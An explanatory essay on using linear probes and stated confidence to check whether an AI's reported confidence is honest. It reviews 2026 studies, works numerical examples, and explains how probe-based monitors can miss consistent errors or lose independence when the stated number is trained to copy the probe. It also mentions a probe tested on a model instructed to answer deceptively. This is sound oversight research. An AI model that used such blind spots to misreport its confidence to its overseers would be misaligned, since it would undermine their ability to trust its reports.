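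Stated confidence can add no information once other estimates of confidence are known. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) estimated confidence without activations, using how close a model's written reasoning came to each possible answer and a second model's judgement of whether the right answer was among the candidates. Once both were known, stated confidence added information in only 6 of 18 combinations of models and question sets.

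There is good evidence that probes can detect some errors that output-based confidence misses, especially when a model repeats the same wrong answer. But part of this advantage often disappears once the baseline includes the question's difficulty or the visible text.

### One claim stated at 70 percent and read at 58

Suppose the AI states 70 percent for a claim and the calibrated probe probability is 58 percent. The overseers used 1,000 answers to fit the map from probe readings to probabilities. They also checked 100 earlier claims to which the AI had assigned 70 percent, and 70 were right. The table gives the standard error from each source.

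| Source of error | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fitting the probe's map to 1,000 answers | 2.0 |
| Spread among equally good probes | 6.3 |
| Checking the stated 70 percent on 100 claims | 4.6 |
| Combined, if independent | 8.1 |

The gap is 12 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −4 to 28, so the overseers can't rule out that the two calibrated values are equal. Marking more claims stated at 70 percent wouldn't be enough to rule it out, because the probe's own error of 6.6 points already gives a margin of 13, which is larger than the gap.

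The table also leaves out errors that are hard to quantify. If the claim is unlike those in the calibration set, the probe could be off by much more, as Xi and colleagues' trivia probe was on mathematics. Grading mistakes would shrink the gap if the same grader marked the answers for both numbers.

A real gap of 12 points would not be unusual either. The standard deviation of 11.4 points that Ghosh and colleagues found was for sampling agreement, not a probe. If the overseers' two signals varied as much, gaps of 12 points or more would occur on roughly three claims in ten.

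Even if both numbers were exact, they wouldn't determine the probability that the claim is true given both of them. That probability is 58 percent if the probe already contains all the information in the stated number, and 70 percent if the stated number contains all the information in the probe. It can also lie outside that range. Suppose the base rate is 50 percent and the two signals provide independent evidence. Both numbers are above the base rate, and their odds of 2.33 and 1.38 multiply to give 3.22, or a probability of 76 percent.

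To find out which of these applies, the overseers need earlier answers for which the AI stated 70 percent and the probe gave about 58 percent. If they check 100 of these answers and 61 are right, their best estimate for the new claim is 61 percent, give or take about 10 points.

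## Whether the probe and the stated number read the same internal state

Checking 100 earlier answers can improve the overseers' estimate for the new claim, but it doesn't explain why the AI wrote 70 percent when the estimate from its activations was 58 percent. Both numbers might come from one internal signal that loses information when the AI writes its answer, or they might come from different signals.

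### Two probes at right angles

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained a separate probe for each signal. They studied three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama, Qwen and Mistral) on four datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. They used three prompts:

- solve the problem, with no mention of confidence
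- rate the chance of solving it from 0 to 100, without solving it
- give the rating first, then solve the problem

The accuracy probe reads the activation at the last token of the solving prompt and predicts the share of right answers over 50 attempts. The confidence probe reads the activation at the last token of the rating prompt and predicts the number the model will write. In the version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training, these linear probes explained up to 55 and 85 percent of the variance on test questions, respectively. The cosine similarity between their weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the two vectors were almost at right angles. Miao and Ungar infer that the model probably keeps its likelihood of being right and its stated confidence in separate parts of activation space. They attribute the resulting overconfidence to a failure to read out what the model knows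 rather than to a lack of knowledge.

To test whether they could control the stated number, they asked for ratings under 11 versions of the rating prompt, most of which told the model how cautious or confident to be. For each question, they took the average activation when the model stated more than 75 percent and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25 percent. They averaged these differences over all questions to get a steering vector. Adding it to Llama's activations raised the average stated confidence on mathematics from 45 to 86 percent, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18 percent. A vector computed on mathematics also worked on the other datasets, although Qwen's averages there moved by only about 11 points from one extreme to the other.

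The vector clearly influences the stated number. But it captures the effect of giving the model different instructions for the same question, so it may not be what makes the model more confident about one question than another.

### What the angle leaves out

Weights at right angles don't imply unrelated scores. If two probes with weights w₁ and w₂ read the same activations, the correlation between their scores is

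r = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. The cosine is the same formula without Σ. The two formulas are sure to give the same value only if the activations vary equally in every direction.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 3 or −3, the second is 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. Probe A has weights (1, 1) and probe B has weights (1, −1), so their cosine is 0.

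| Activation | Score of probe A | Score of probe B |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 4 |
| (−3, 1) | −2 | −4 |
| (−3, −1) | −4 | −2 |

The two numbers are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1, so the top of the formula is 9 − 1 = 8 and the bottom is √(10 × 10) = 10. The scores correlate at 0.8 because both probes depend mostly on the first number. If the variances were swapped, the same weights would give a correlation of −0.8.

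Activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that their activations had 8,192 numbers but fewer than 100 effective dimensions. The remaining directions count fully in the cosine even though they hardly affect a probe's scores. Chance would also produce a cosine near zero, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative.

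Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested the ordinary cosine and the covariance-weighted cosine in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. They measured each probe's similarity to a reference probe trained on a new dataset, and used it to predict how well the first probe would rank cases in that dataset. The covariance-weighted cosine predicted this with an R² above 0.93 in every condition, while the R² for the ordinary cosine ranged from 0.06 to 0.72.

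Another problem with Miao and Ungar's comparison is that they trained the two probes on activations from different prompts. Poulis and colleagues found that just adding an instruction to judge a statement rotated a truth probe's direction by almost 90 degrees. Some of the angle between the accuracy and confidence probes may therefore come from the difference in prompts.

Miao and Ungar recognise that comparing single weight vectors can miss shared structure, so in an appendix they fit both kinds of probe to the same activations and extract ten directions for each. They regard one result as their strongest evidence: the confidence probe kept 96 to 99 percent of its R² after they removed the ten accuracy directions from the activations. But this test can't detect correlation like that in the table above, where removing probe A's direction from every activation leaves all of probe B's scores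 unchanged, even though the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8.

Two other results in the appendix measure the overlap directly. The best-matched combinations of accuracy and confidence directions correlated at 0.40 at most, and usually at 0.23 to 0.36. The accuracy directions alone explained no more than 5.6 percent of the variance in stated confidence, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. The two signals therefore seem largely separate in these models, based on these weak correlations rather than on the right angle.

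Even a weak correlation between the two probes' scores may only reflect the correlation between the model's accuracy and its stated confidence, which can be measured without looking at the activations. Each probe learns to predict its label, so the scores will be correlated if the labels are. If the probes' errors are unrelated, the correlation between accuracy and stated confidence equals the correlation between the probe scores times 0.68, which is √(0.55 × 0.85). A correlation of only 0.10 between accuracy and stated confidence would then give a correlation of about 0.15 between the probe scores.

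### Rating and solving in one reply

Miao and Ungar also computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activation of low-confidence cases from that of high-confidence cases, and computed an accuracy direction the same way. Under the rating prompt, the cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26 at layer 21, but under the prompt that asks for a rating and a solution, it fell to −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that signs of effort on hard problems inflate the model's confidence.

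These cosines aren't comparable with the 0.04 for probe weights, because a probe's weights needn't point from one group to the other. A probe can give weight to some dimensions just to cancel noise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the two kinds of direction in 150 probes. The difference between group averages almost coincided with the pattern of activity associated with the probe's output, but the median cosine between that pattern and the probe's weights was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in another.

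A single strong feature of the questions, such as their length, could also explain the opposition between the averages. If longer problems led to higher ratings but fewer right answers, the two differences would point in opposite directions along whatever encodes length. The effect must come from the prompt or from the model's preparation for the task, not from written reasoning, because Miao and Ungar read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

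### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

A stated number that is nearly unrelated to accuracy may still be closely related to whether the model gives its answer. In Kumaran's experiment, stated confidence predicted whether a model would later give or withhold its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and format, AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for giving or withholding the answer than for correctness. It was also higher in 15 of 16 combinations that used reasoning models.

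Kumaran then trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B, reading the position just after the answer. One predicted whether the model would later give or withhold the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some of this difference is expected, because the model itself decides whether to give the answer. The cosine between the two probes' weights was −0.01, which proves little for the reasons above.

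The decision scores fell into two clusters, and the smaller one had 15.7 percent of the weight, close to the 15.3 percent of answers that the model later withheld. At the last token of the question, the decision probe reached only 0.68, so most of the signal appears once the model has settled on an answer.

Stated confidence seems to originate at the same position. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that models represent their confidence just after the answer, before the prompt asks for a rating, and retrieve it when they write the number. *Wired for Overconfidence* identifies a small set of components that inflate the stated number. In tests that substituted a different answer, these components responded to whichever answer the model was committed to, largely regardless of whether it was right.

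Kumaran also tested for a causal link by steering Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was at right angles to the token-probability direction. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Kumaran didn't repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate cleanly (their cosine was about 0.80). *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise finds that a direction derived from stated confidence generalises to commitment to an answer.

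However, a model that overestimates its chance of being right would produce much the same pattern. It would state high confidence and also give the answer, so its confidence would predict its choice better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can count as confidence even if it is inaccurate. The experiment shows that stated confidence is a poor measure of correctness, but it can't fully distinguish readiness to commit from a mistaken estimate.

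### Corrupted reasoning chains

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in arithmetic problems with two to four steps by replacing the result of an earlier step with a wrong value, such as one ten times too large, and letting the model continue. They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

Probes distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, and detected kinds of error absent from their training data with an AUROC above 0.91. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models used only the two ends of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

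The probe detects errors in the chain, while the stated number is the model's confidence in its final answer, which an error in the chain doesn't always change. A mismatch between the two therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model detected an error and failed to mention it. The probe predicted whether a planted error would spoil the final answer no better than chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Without extended reasoning, the models got 23 to 31 percent of the clean problems right, and the planted errors lowered this by 4 to 8 points, so even a perfectly informed confidence score would have been only a few points lower on corrupted chains. Ignoring the corruption was not the main reason the models' scores were useless.

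The probe may work without the model's computation. A probe on the average of the token embeddings, before the first layer, had an AUROC of about 0.91, so much of the signal must come from which numbers and words appear in the text. Goel and colleagues claim only that a probe can decode the signal, and one of their interventions supports that caution. When they had the model redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged 32 to 39 percent of chains instead of 96 to 100 percent, but accuracy didn't improve.

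### Three explanations for the gap

| Explanation | What it predicts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails to read out knowledge it has | Repairing the last step makes the stated number accurate | Accuracy probes and steering in Miao and Ungar |
| The stated number reports commitment | The number follows the model's choices more closely than the truth | Kumaran's withholding experiment |
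| The probe detects information the model doesn't use | Removing that information leaves the model's behaviour unchanged | Corrupted chains in Goel and colleagues |

Miao and Ungar support the failed-readout explanation with a steering experiment. For each question, they used the accuracy probe's calibrated estimate to choose how strongly to steer the model, so that it stated roughly that number. This lowered the ECE on mathematics from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. But the probe had learned from labelled outcomes, and the same method could have made the model state a random number. The improvement shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model had access to it and failed to report it.

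*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a clearer case of failed readout. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered YES every time it was asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises, across 1,200 conclusions. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The model's preference for YES over NO, measured before it chose a token, had an AUROC of 0.89, but it was shifted so far towards YES that it never crossed the threshold for answering NO. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent without access to the activations.

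Overseers can look for the same fault in stated confidence. If the stated number ranks answers well but is too high, a calibration map will correct it. If it ranks them poorly, overseers can check the token probabilities of the digits, which may contain information that the written number loses. If those also rank answers poorly but the probe ranks them well, the probe's information is missing from the model's output, and overseers need to find out whether the model uses it.

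To test whether a probe's reading and the model's stated confidence come from the same internal state, researchers have to change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked them twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by influence on the model's True or False answer. The two rankings shared only about 12 percent of their top features. Removing shared features changed up to 27 percent of answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. A probe can therefore combine information that drives the model's answers with information that hardly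 affects them. Nobody seems to have run this test on stated confidence.

Both explanations could be true. In Gemma 4, steering along the part of the token-probability direction that was separate from stated confidence also changed which answers the model withheld. Some evidence about the answer apparently affects the model's choices but isn't fully reflected in its stated number. This fits both a failed readout and a number that reflects commitment.

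A probe's score can also follow the model's commitment to an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on the first turn of a conversation and kept it fixed while the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept. If the overseers' probe behaves the same way, its reading and the stated 70 percent could agree because both reflect the model's commitment to the claim.

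The commitment explanation of stated confidence has the best support because its evidence includes behaviour in eight models as well as probes. The evidence that models encode their own accuracy but don't report it is weaker because it comes mostly from classifiers that researchers trained on the right answers.

### Training the stated number to match the probe

Developers can also close the gap by training. Xi and colleagues did this with their trivia probe and call the method probe-guided self-distillation (Probe-SD). It works as follows:

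1. The reasoning model writes 20 answers to each training question, each with a chain of thought and a stated confidence.
2. The probe scores each answer, and a program replaces the stated number with that score. For example, Qwen named York instead of Glasgow as the first British European City of Culture and stated 85 percent. The probe gave 0.665, so the program changed 85 to 66.
3. A second model checks that the wording still fits the new number, so that "definitely true" doesn't appear next to 35 percent.
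4. The researchers train the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the edited answers.

The trained model states its confidence in ordinary text and no longer needs the probe. Averaged over three sets of factual questions that weren't used in training, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. The same training with the original numbers gave 0.522, so the improvement came from replacing them. The trained model's ECE was also lower than the 0.274 of the recalibrated stated confidence. Ranking also improved, with AUROC rising from 0.715 to 0.783.

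Training on the probe's scores worked better than training on the measured share of right answers, which gave an ECE of 0.227. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on what the model's activations already encode.

The result shows that a model can learn to state much of the information a probe detects, but not that the original model's stated confidence was a report of it. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state how often its own sampled answers were right. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.554 to 0.774, but nearly every number it wrote was 5 or 95. Cacioli similarly cautions that the improvement doesn't demonstrate a change in the model's underlying capacity to judge itself.

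After such training, agreement between the stated number and the probe is no longer independent evidence. Suppose the base rate is 50 percent, and both the probe and the AI give a claim 70 percent. If the two signals were independent, multiplying their odds of 2.33 would give 5.44, or an 84 percent chance that the claim is true. If the AI has learned to copy the probe, the second 70 percent adds no information and the chance is still 70 percent. Real signals usually overlap somewhat even before training, but training towards the probe removes most of their remaining independence.

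Xi and colleagues looked at the quarter of trivia answers where the original stated confidence exceeded the probe's score by the most. On these answers, the number stated by the Probe-SD model differed from the probe's score by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.59 for a model trained in the same way on the original numbers.

The trained model also inherits the probe's mistakes. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, Xi and colleagues selected questions where the model chose the same wrong answer however they ordered the options. The probe still gave these answers an average score of 0.67, and the trained model's stated confidence was high too. An overseer who took agreement between the probe and the stated confidence as confirmation would be most misled about the errors the model makes most consistently.

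A new probe on the trained model wouldn't fully restore an independent check. The model now has to compute something close to the old probe's score to write its number, and the new probe might pick that up. The overseers would need evidence not used in the training, such as newly marked answers or a source containing the fact.

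## Whether a calibrated probe probability is the model's own degree of belief

If an AI states 95 percent for a claim and a calibrated probe returns 10 percent, overseers may suspect the AI of misreporting its confidence. To support that suspicion, they would have to know what the AI believes, but the probe only estimates how often answers with similar activations are right.

### Two probabilities for one false claim

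Suppose a model has learned the false claim that Saturn has the shortest day of any planet. It answers Saturn on every attempt and states 95 percent confidence. It also rejects Jupiter when asked about it directly, and relies on the claim in later calculations. The best possible correctness probe returns 10 percent, because nine in ten earlier answers with similar activations were wrong.

The 10 percent is an observer's probability that the claim is true, given the activations and the record of earlier answers, while the 95 percent is the model's credence, or degree of belief. The observer's number is closer to the truth, but the model reported its credence sincerely, so the 85-point gap is not evidence that it lied.

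A calibrated probe probability can differ from the model's degree of belief, or credence, even if the probe reads that credence perfectly. Suppose the activations encode the credence exactly and nothing else that bears on the answer, and 80 percent of the claims the model holds at 0.95 are true. A calibrated probe must then return 0.80 for those claims, because calibration replaces each credence with the fraction of claims held at that credence that are true. A calibrated probe can match all of a model's credences only if those credences are themselves calibrated. The probe's raw score can't simply be read as the credence either, because its scale depends on training choices such as the penalty on large weights.

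Information in the activations also may not amount to belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife. Likewise, a probe that predicts correctness shows that the activations carry information about correctness.

### Wrong in every option order

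Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B each multiple-choice question with the options in four orders, then grouped the questions by the model's most common answer in each order. One group consists of likely misconceptions.

| Most common answer | Accuracy | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer in all four orders | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.938 |
| Answer changes with the order | 0.420 | 0.573 | 0.848 |
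| Same wrong answer in all four orders | 0.044 | 0.674 | 0.889 |

In the last row, the probe gave 0.67, while an observer who could recognise misconceptions would give about 0.04. This gap is consistent with the probe's low ECE of 0.030 over all questions, because Xi and colleagues selected this group by outcome, and any imperfect forecaster looks overconfident on cases selected for having gone wrong. The gap does show that overseers can't use the probe to detect most of these errors.

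The three probe averages give further evidence about what the probe detects. From the second row to the third, the probe's average rises by 10 points while accuracy falls, which would not happen if the probe detected only correctness. The first and third rows differ by 23 points, but they should be about equal if the probe detected only how firmly the model holds its answer, assuming the model is equally firm in both. So the probe seems to respond to some mixture of firmness and correctness, or to something related to both, such as how familiar the question is. Neither "observer's probability" nor "credence" describes that mixture well.

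The stated confidence of 0.89 is consistent with a sincere report of a firm misconception. But it is weak evidence of one, because the model stated nearly the same confidence (0.85) on questions where its answer depended on the order of the options.

### Rival answers to the same question

Xi and colleagues' trivia probe was also weak at ranking right answers above wrong ones for the same question, with an AUROC of about 0.65. This limits the resolution of the probe's output as an observer's probability. The probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer, and picking the highest-scoring of several answers worked about as well as taking a majority vote.

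A probe that registers only the question is a more serious problem if its number is supposed to be a credence. In the earlier planet example, such a probe would give every reply 0.60, whether the answer is Jupiter, Saturn or Neptune. It would be calibrated, because six of the ten replies are right. But credences in three mutually exclusive claims should add up to at most 1, and these add up to 1.8. The 0.60 makes sense as the chance that a reply to this question is right, but not as a degree of belief in each answer.

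Stated confidence has the same problem. Confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question should add up to at most 1, but the original Qwen model's stated confidences added up to 2.29 on average, and to more than 2 on a third of the questions. After the model was trained on the probe's scores, the average was 1.38.

A defender of credences could answer that each number comes from a separate reply with its own chain of thought, so the model may have been convinced of Saturn in one reply and of Jupiter in another. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers some support for this. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from which reasoning the model had written. The same defence could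 be made for a probe that reads after the reasoning, but its number would then be the credence of one reply, not of the model in general.

### Accuracy, uniformity and use

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can satisfy each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

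The accuracy criterion requires the decoded values to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. For credences, a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score measures this. A calibrated correctness probe with good resolution passes almost automatically, because researchers trained it on right and wrong answers. But the criterion doesn't cover the model's misconceptions, on which a belief probe should be wrong too. A probe that returned 10 percent for Saturn would therefore be too accurate to be reading the model's belief.

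Accuracy also can't show whether a probe detects truth or a property that usually accompanies it. Researchers need well-settled claims for their labels, and the true ones are usually also accepted by scientists and easy to verify online. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the accuracy of existing probes fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after the probes were trained on other negated sentences. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

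Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. The trivia probe's probability scale carried over to questions about named entities but not to mathematics, where the probe still ranked answers well. Similarly, in *When Role-playing*, a truth probe trained on plain text still ranked true statements above false ones in chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen3-8B, but its scores had a different offset than in plain text. The study therefore reports differences between scores rather than absolute scores.

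If overseers have to refit the calibration map for each subject or format, the probe's ranking may be uniform across them, but its probability isn't. Refitting is legitimate for an observer's probability, because the same activations can correspond to different success rates in different subjects. But a credence of 0.7 should be the same degree of belief in chemistry as in film history. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement that depends on the available methods, so a general rule for how the offset changes could restore uniformity.

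Use means that the model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write. For example, suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If a researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use.

Training a correctness probe doesn't ensure that its calibrated probability is the model's own degree of belief. In Tiwari and colleagues' deception experiment, most of the features that aligned best with a truth probe were not the ones that most influenced the model's answers. The overseers could lower the activation along their probe's direction and check whether the AI withdraws its claim, looks for confirmation or refuses to bet on it. A change in the stated number alone wouldn't be enough, because the intervention might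 affect only how the AI writes percentages. A further difficulty, raised by Herrmann and Levinstein, is that a truthful model and a deceptive one would both use true beliefs but behave quite differently.

### Coherence as a test without labels

Coherence means that the values obey the laws of probability. The values for a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and a paraphrase should get the same value as the original. You can check this without knowing whether the claim is true. For example, a model's credences that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd should add up to 1, even though no one knows which is true.

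Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?*, give the example of a system that puts the chance that a claim has support at 0.7 and the chance that it lacks support at 0.6. Both values can be calibrated because each is averaged over a different group of cases. Over many cases, 70 percent of the positive statements given 0.7 can be true, and so can 60 percent of the negative statements given 0.6. But someone who paid 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is supported, and 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it isn't, would spend $1.30 to get back $1 and so lose 30 cents either way.

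Incoherent values are also less accurate. The nearest coherent values to 0.7 and 0.6 are 0.55 and 0.45. If the claim is supported, the squared errors add up to 0.45 for the original pair and 0.405 for the coherent pair. If it isn't, the totals are 0.65 and 0.605. The coherent pair's total error is 0.045 lower in both cases. Hess and Levine cite a general theorem by Predd and colleagues that, for any proper scoring rule, an incoherent forecast has a coherent replacement that scores better whatever the outcome.

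A calibration map can break coherence. Suppose the overseers' probe returns logits of 2.0 for a claim and −2.0 for its negation, giving raw scores of 0.88 and 0.12, which add up to 1. Their Platt map, σ(0.5z − 0.15), turns these into 0.70 and 0.24, which add up to 0.94. The sum falls below 1 because the constant, −0.15, lowers both logits. If the overseers had fitted the map to claims paired with their negations, with opposite logits in each pair, exactly half of the statements would have been true and the best constant would have been zero.

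Separate maps for claims and negations can also make an uninformative probe look coherent. Suppose a probe carries no information about whether a statement is true. If 70 percent of the claims in the calibration set are true, then 30 percent of their negations are. A map fitted to the claims always returns 0.70, and a map fitted to the negations always returns 0.30. Both maps are calibrated, and the probabilities for each claim and its negation add up to 1. The overseers should therefore use one map for both statements and check that the probe separates true statements from false ones.

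A probe trained on the AI's own answers scores answers rather than claims, so its scores must be converted into probabilities for the claims. If the AI answers yes to "Does Saturn have the shortest day?" and the probe gives that answer 0.70, the claim has a probability of 0.70. If the AI answers no to the negated question and the probe again gives 0.70, the negation has a probability of 0.30. Coherence requires the probabilities of the claim and its negation to add up to 1, so the probe must give these two answers equal values.

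### Measured coherence in outputs and probes

In September 2026, Li, He and Li measured coherence in the outputs of two models, TypeSafe's Jev and the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Jev returns a probability instead of text. For Qwen, they obtained probabilities both from its yes and no tokens and from the number it stated. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For each label, they asked whether it was right and whether it was not right, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

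| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs more than 0.1 away | Pairs with both values on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen, stated number | 0.122 | 12% | 12% |
| Qwen, token probability | 0.293 | 67% | 42% |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs, as measured by token probability, and it was no more coherent where it was more confident. Jev's errors were smaller, but still about five times as large as variation between repeated identical requests would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

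The two Qwen rows come from the same model, but its token probabilities add up to too little on average and its stated numbers to slightly too much, so they can't both be its credences. The stated numbers are the better candidate by this test.

A model that fails the test may still have a stable belief. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) notes that separate requests create separate contexts, so the probability axioms alone don't require the replies to agree. It treats agreement as necessary for interpreting the replies as states that don't depend on wording.

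Researchers can test whether a probe's readings contradict each other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the outputs and linear probes of 15 open models on pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A probe that classifies both claims as true must be wrong about one, so this check can detect an error without labels. But probes trained on both claims of each pair often accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, an error the check misses. Among the false claims that two models' probes both accepted, the share that the check could expose ranged from 5 to 77 percent. For outputs, it ranged from 30 to 78 percent.

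A flipped pair is coherent whether the probe correctly reads a misconception or misreads a true belief, so checking coherence doesn't distinguish these cases. The check by Gorbett and colleagues also uses only accept-or-reject verdicts. Nobody seems to have measured how far a correctness probe's calibrated probabilities are from adding up to 1. That test would be less informative for a probe trained with contrast-consistent search, because the training pushes its scores to add up to 1.

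### Whether models have credences to measure

A probe can match or miss a model's credence only if the model has one. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They distinguish measuring a credence from eliciting a calibrated probability. An engineer who wants warnings about errors needs only the calibrated probability, but a claim about the model's honesty requires its credence. Keeling and Street also warn that even if models have credences, the numbers researchers attribute to them could be generally false, because the techniques may not track the models' actual credences.

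Smolin and Wilder have since made a stronger case from behaviour. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they collected 16 outputs, including a stated probability, ratings on a scale, and decisions under various thresholds, costs and bets. They then inferred a single number z for each case, assuming that the log odds of each decision were linear in logit z.

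In the most capable models, z predicted outputs that were not used to infer it, with a concordance (a generalisation of AUROC) of 0.8 to 0.95. Adding a second hidden number didn't detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 percent of the predictive performance. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions changed when the researchers presented the same stakes as a bet instead of a threshold.

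This z is much closer to a credence than a correctness probe's output, because it is fitted to the model's behaviour and not to the truth. A firm misconception would therefore get a high value. The result also suggests that a capable model's stated number is a good guide to its credence, although Smolin and Wilder didn't compare it with a probe. They anchored the scale of z to the stated probabilities, so the size of z is not an independent check on the stated number. The model's decisions are a better check, and the strongest model's decisions came close to the thresholds in its instructions.

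Smolin and Wilder's findings are more favourable than those of Wang and colleagues, whose models hardly changed their choices when the penalty for a wrong answer rose. One possible reason is that Smolin and Wilder asked about outside events, while Wang and colleagues asked models whether to submit their own answers. A habit of answering could outweigh the penalty in that task.

Hofweber and colleagues think the answer depends on how the model was trained. If it was trained only to predict text, the function of its internal states is to fit that text. They argue that such states aren't beliefs, because a false belief is always defective, while a false state that helps with prediction isn't. Fine-tuning for truthfulness can give the states the additional function of being true. The model's credences are required to obey the laws of probability only if they have this function, because the argument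 that incoherence reduces accuracy applies only to states that are supposed to be true. The training text contradicts itself, so there may be good reason for a model that merely fits it well to be incoherent.

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim as the probability that it assents when asked about the claim, divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents. This is close to the yes-or-no token probability that Li, He and Li measured. Hofweber and colleagues don't require credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1, so on their view Qwen3.8-27B could have credences and be badly irrational. Herrmann and Levinstein would instead treat the failure to add up to 1 as making the number less like a belief. Hofweber and colleagues also say that their definition doesn't work for models that can answer contrary to what they believe, so it can't support an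 honesty check.

A model could also have beliefs without any single internal quantity that plays the role of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track the truth using different mechanisms for different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but a probe would have no single representation to find. Smolin and Wilder likewise leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. One number could summarise a model's behaviour even if no direction in its activations encodes it.

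Hess and Levine suspect that a model's beliefs, where it has them, come from a bundle of internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. They propose training probes at several layers on several phrasings of related claims, then measuring how far the full set of probe values is from the nearest coherent set. If the values are nearly coherent, it makes sense to say that the model has beliefs about those claims, including uncertain beliefs such as 50 percent confidence that a coin will land heads. If they aren't, either the model has no settled belief or the probes have missed the right heuristics. The overseers' five equally good probes, with readings from 62 to 78 percent, might each reflect a different heuristic, and their average of 70 percent need not be a degree of belief that the AI holds.
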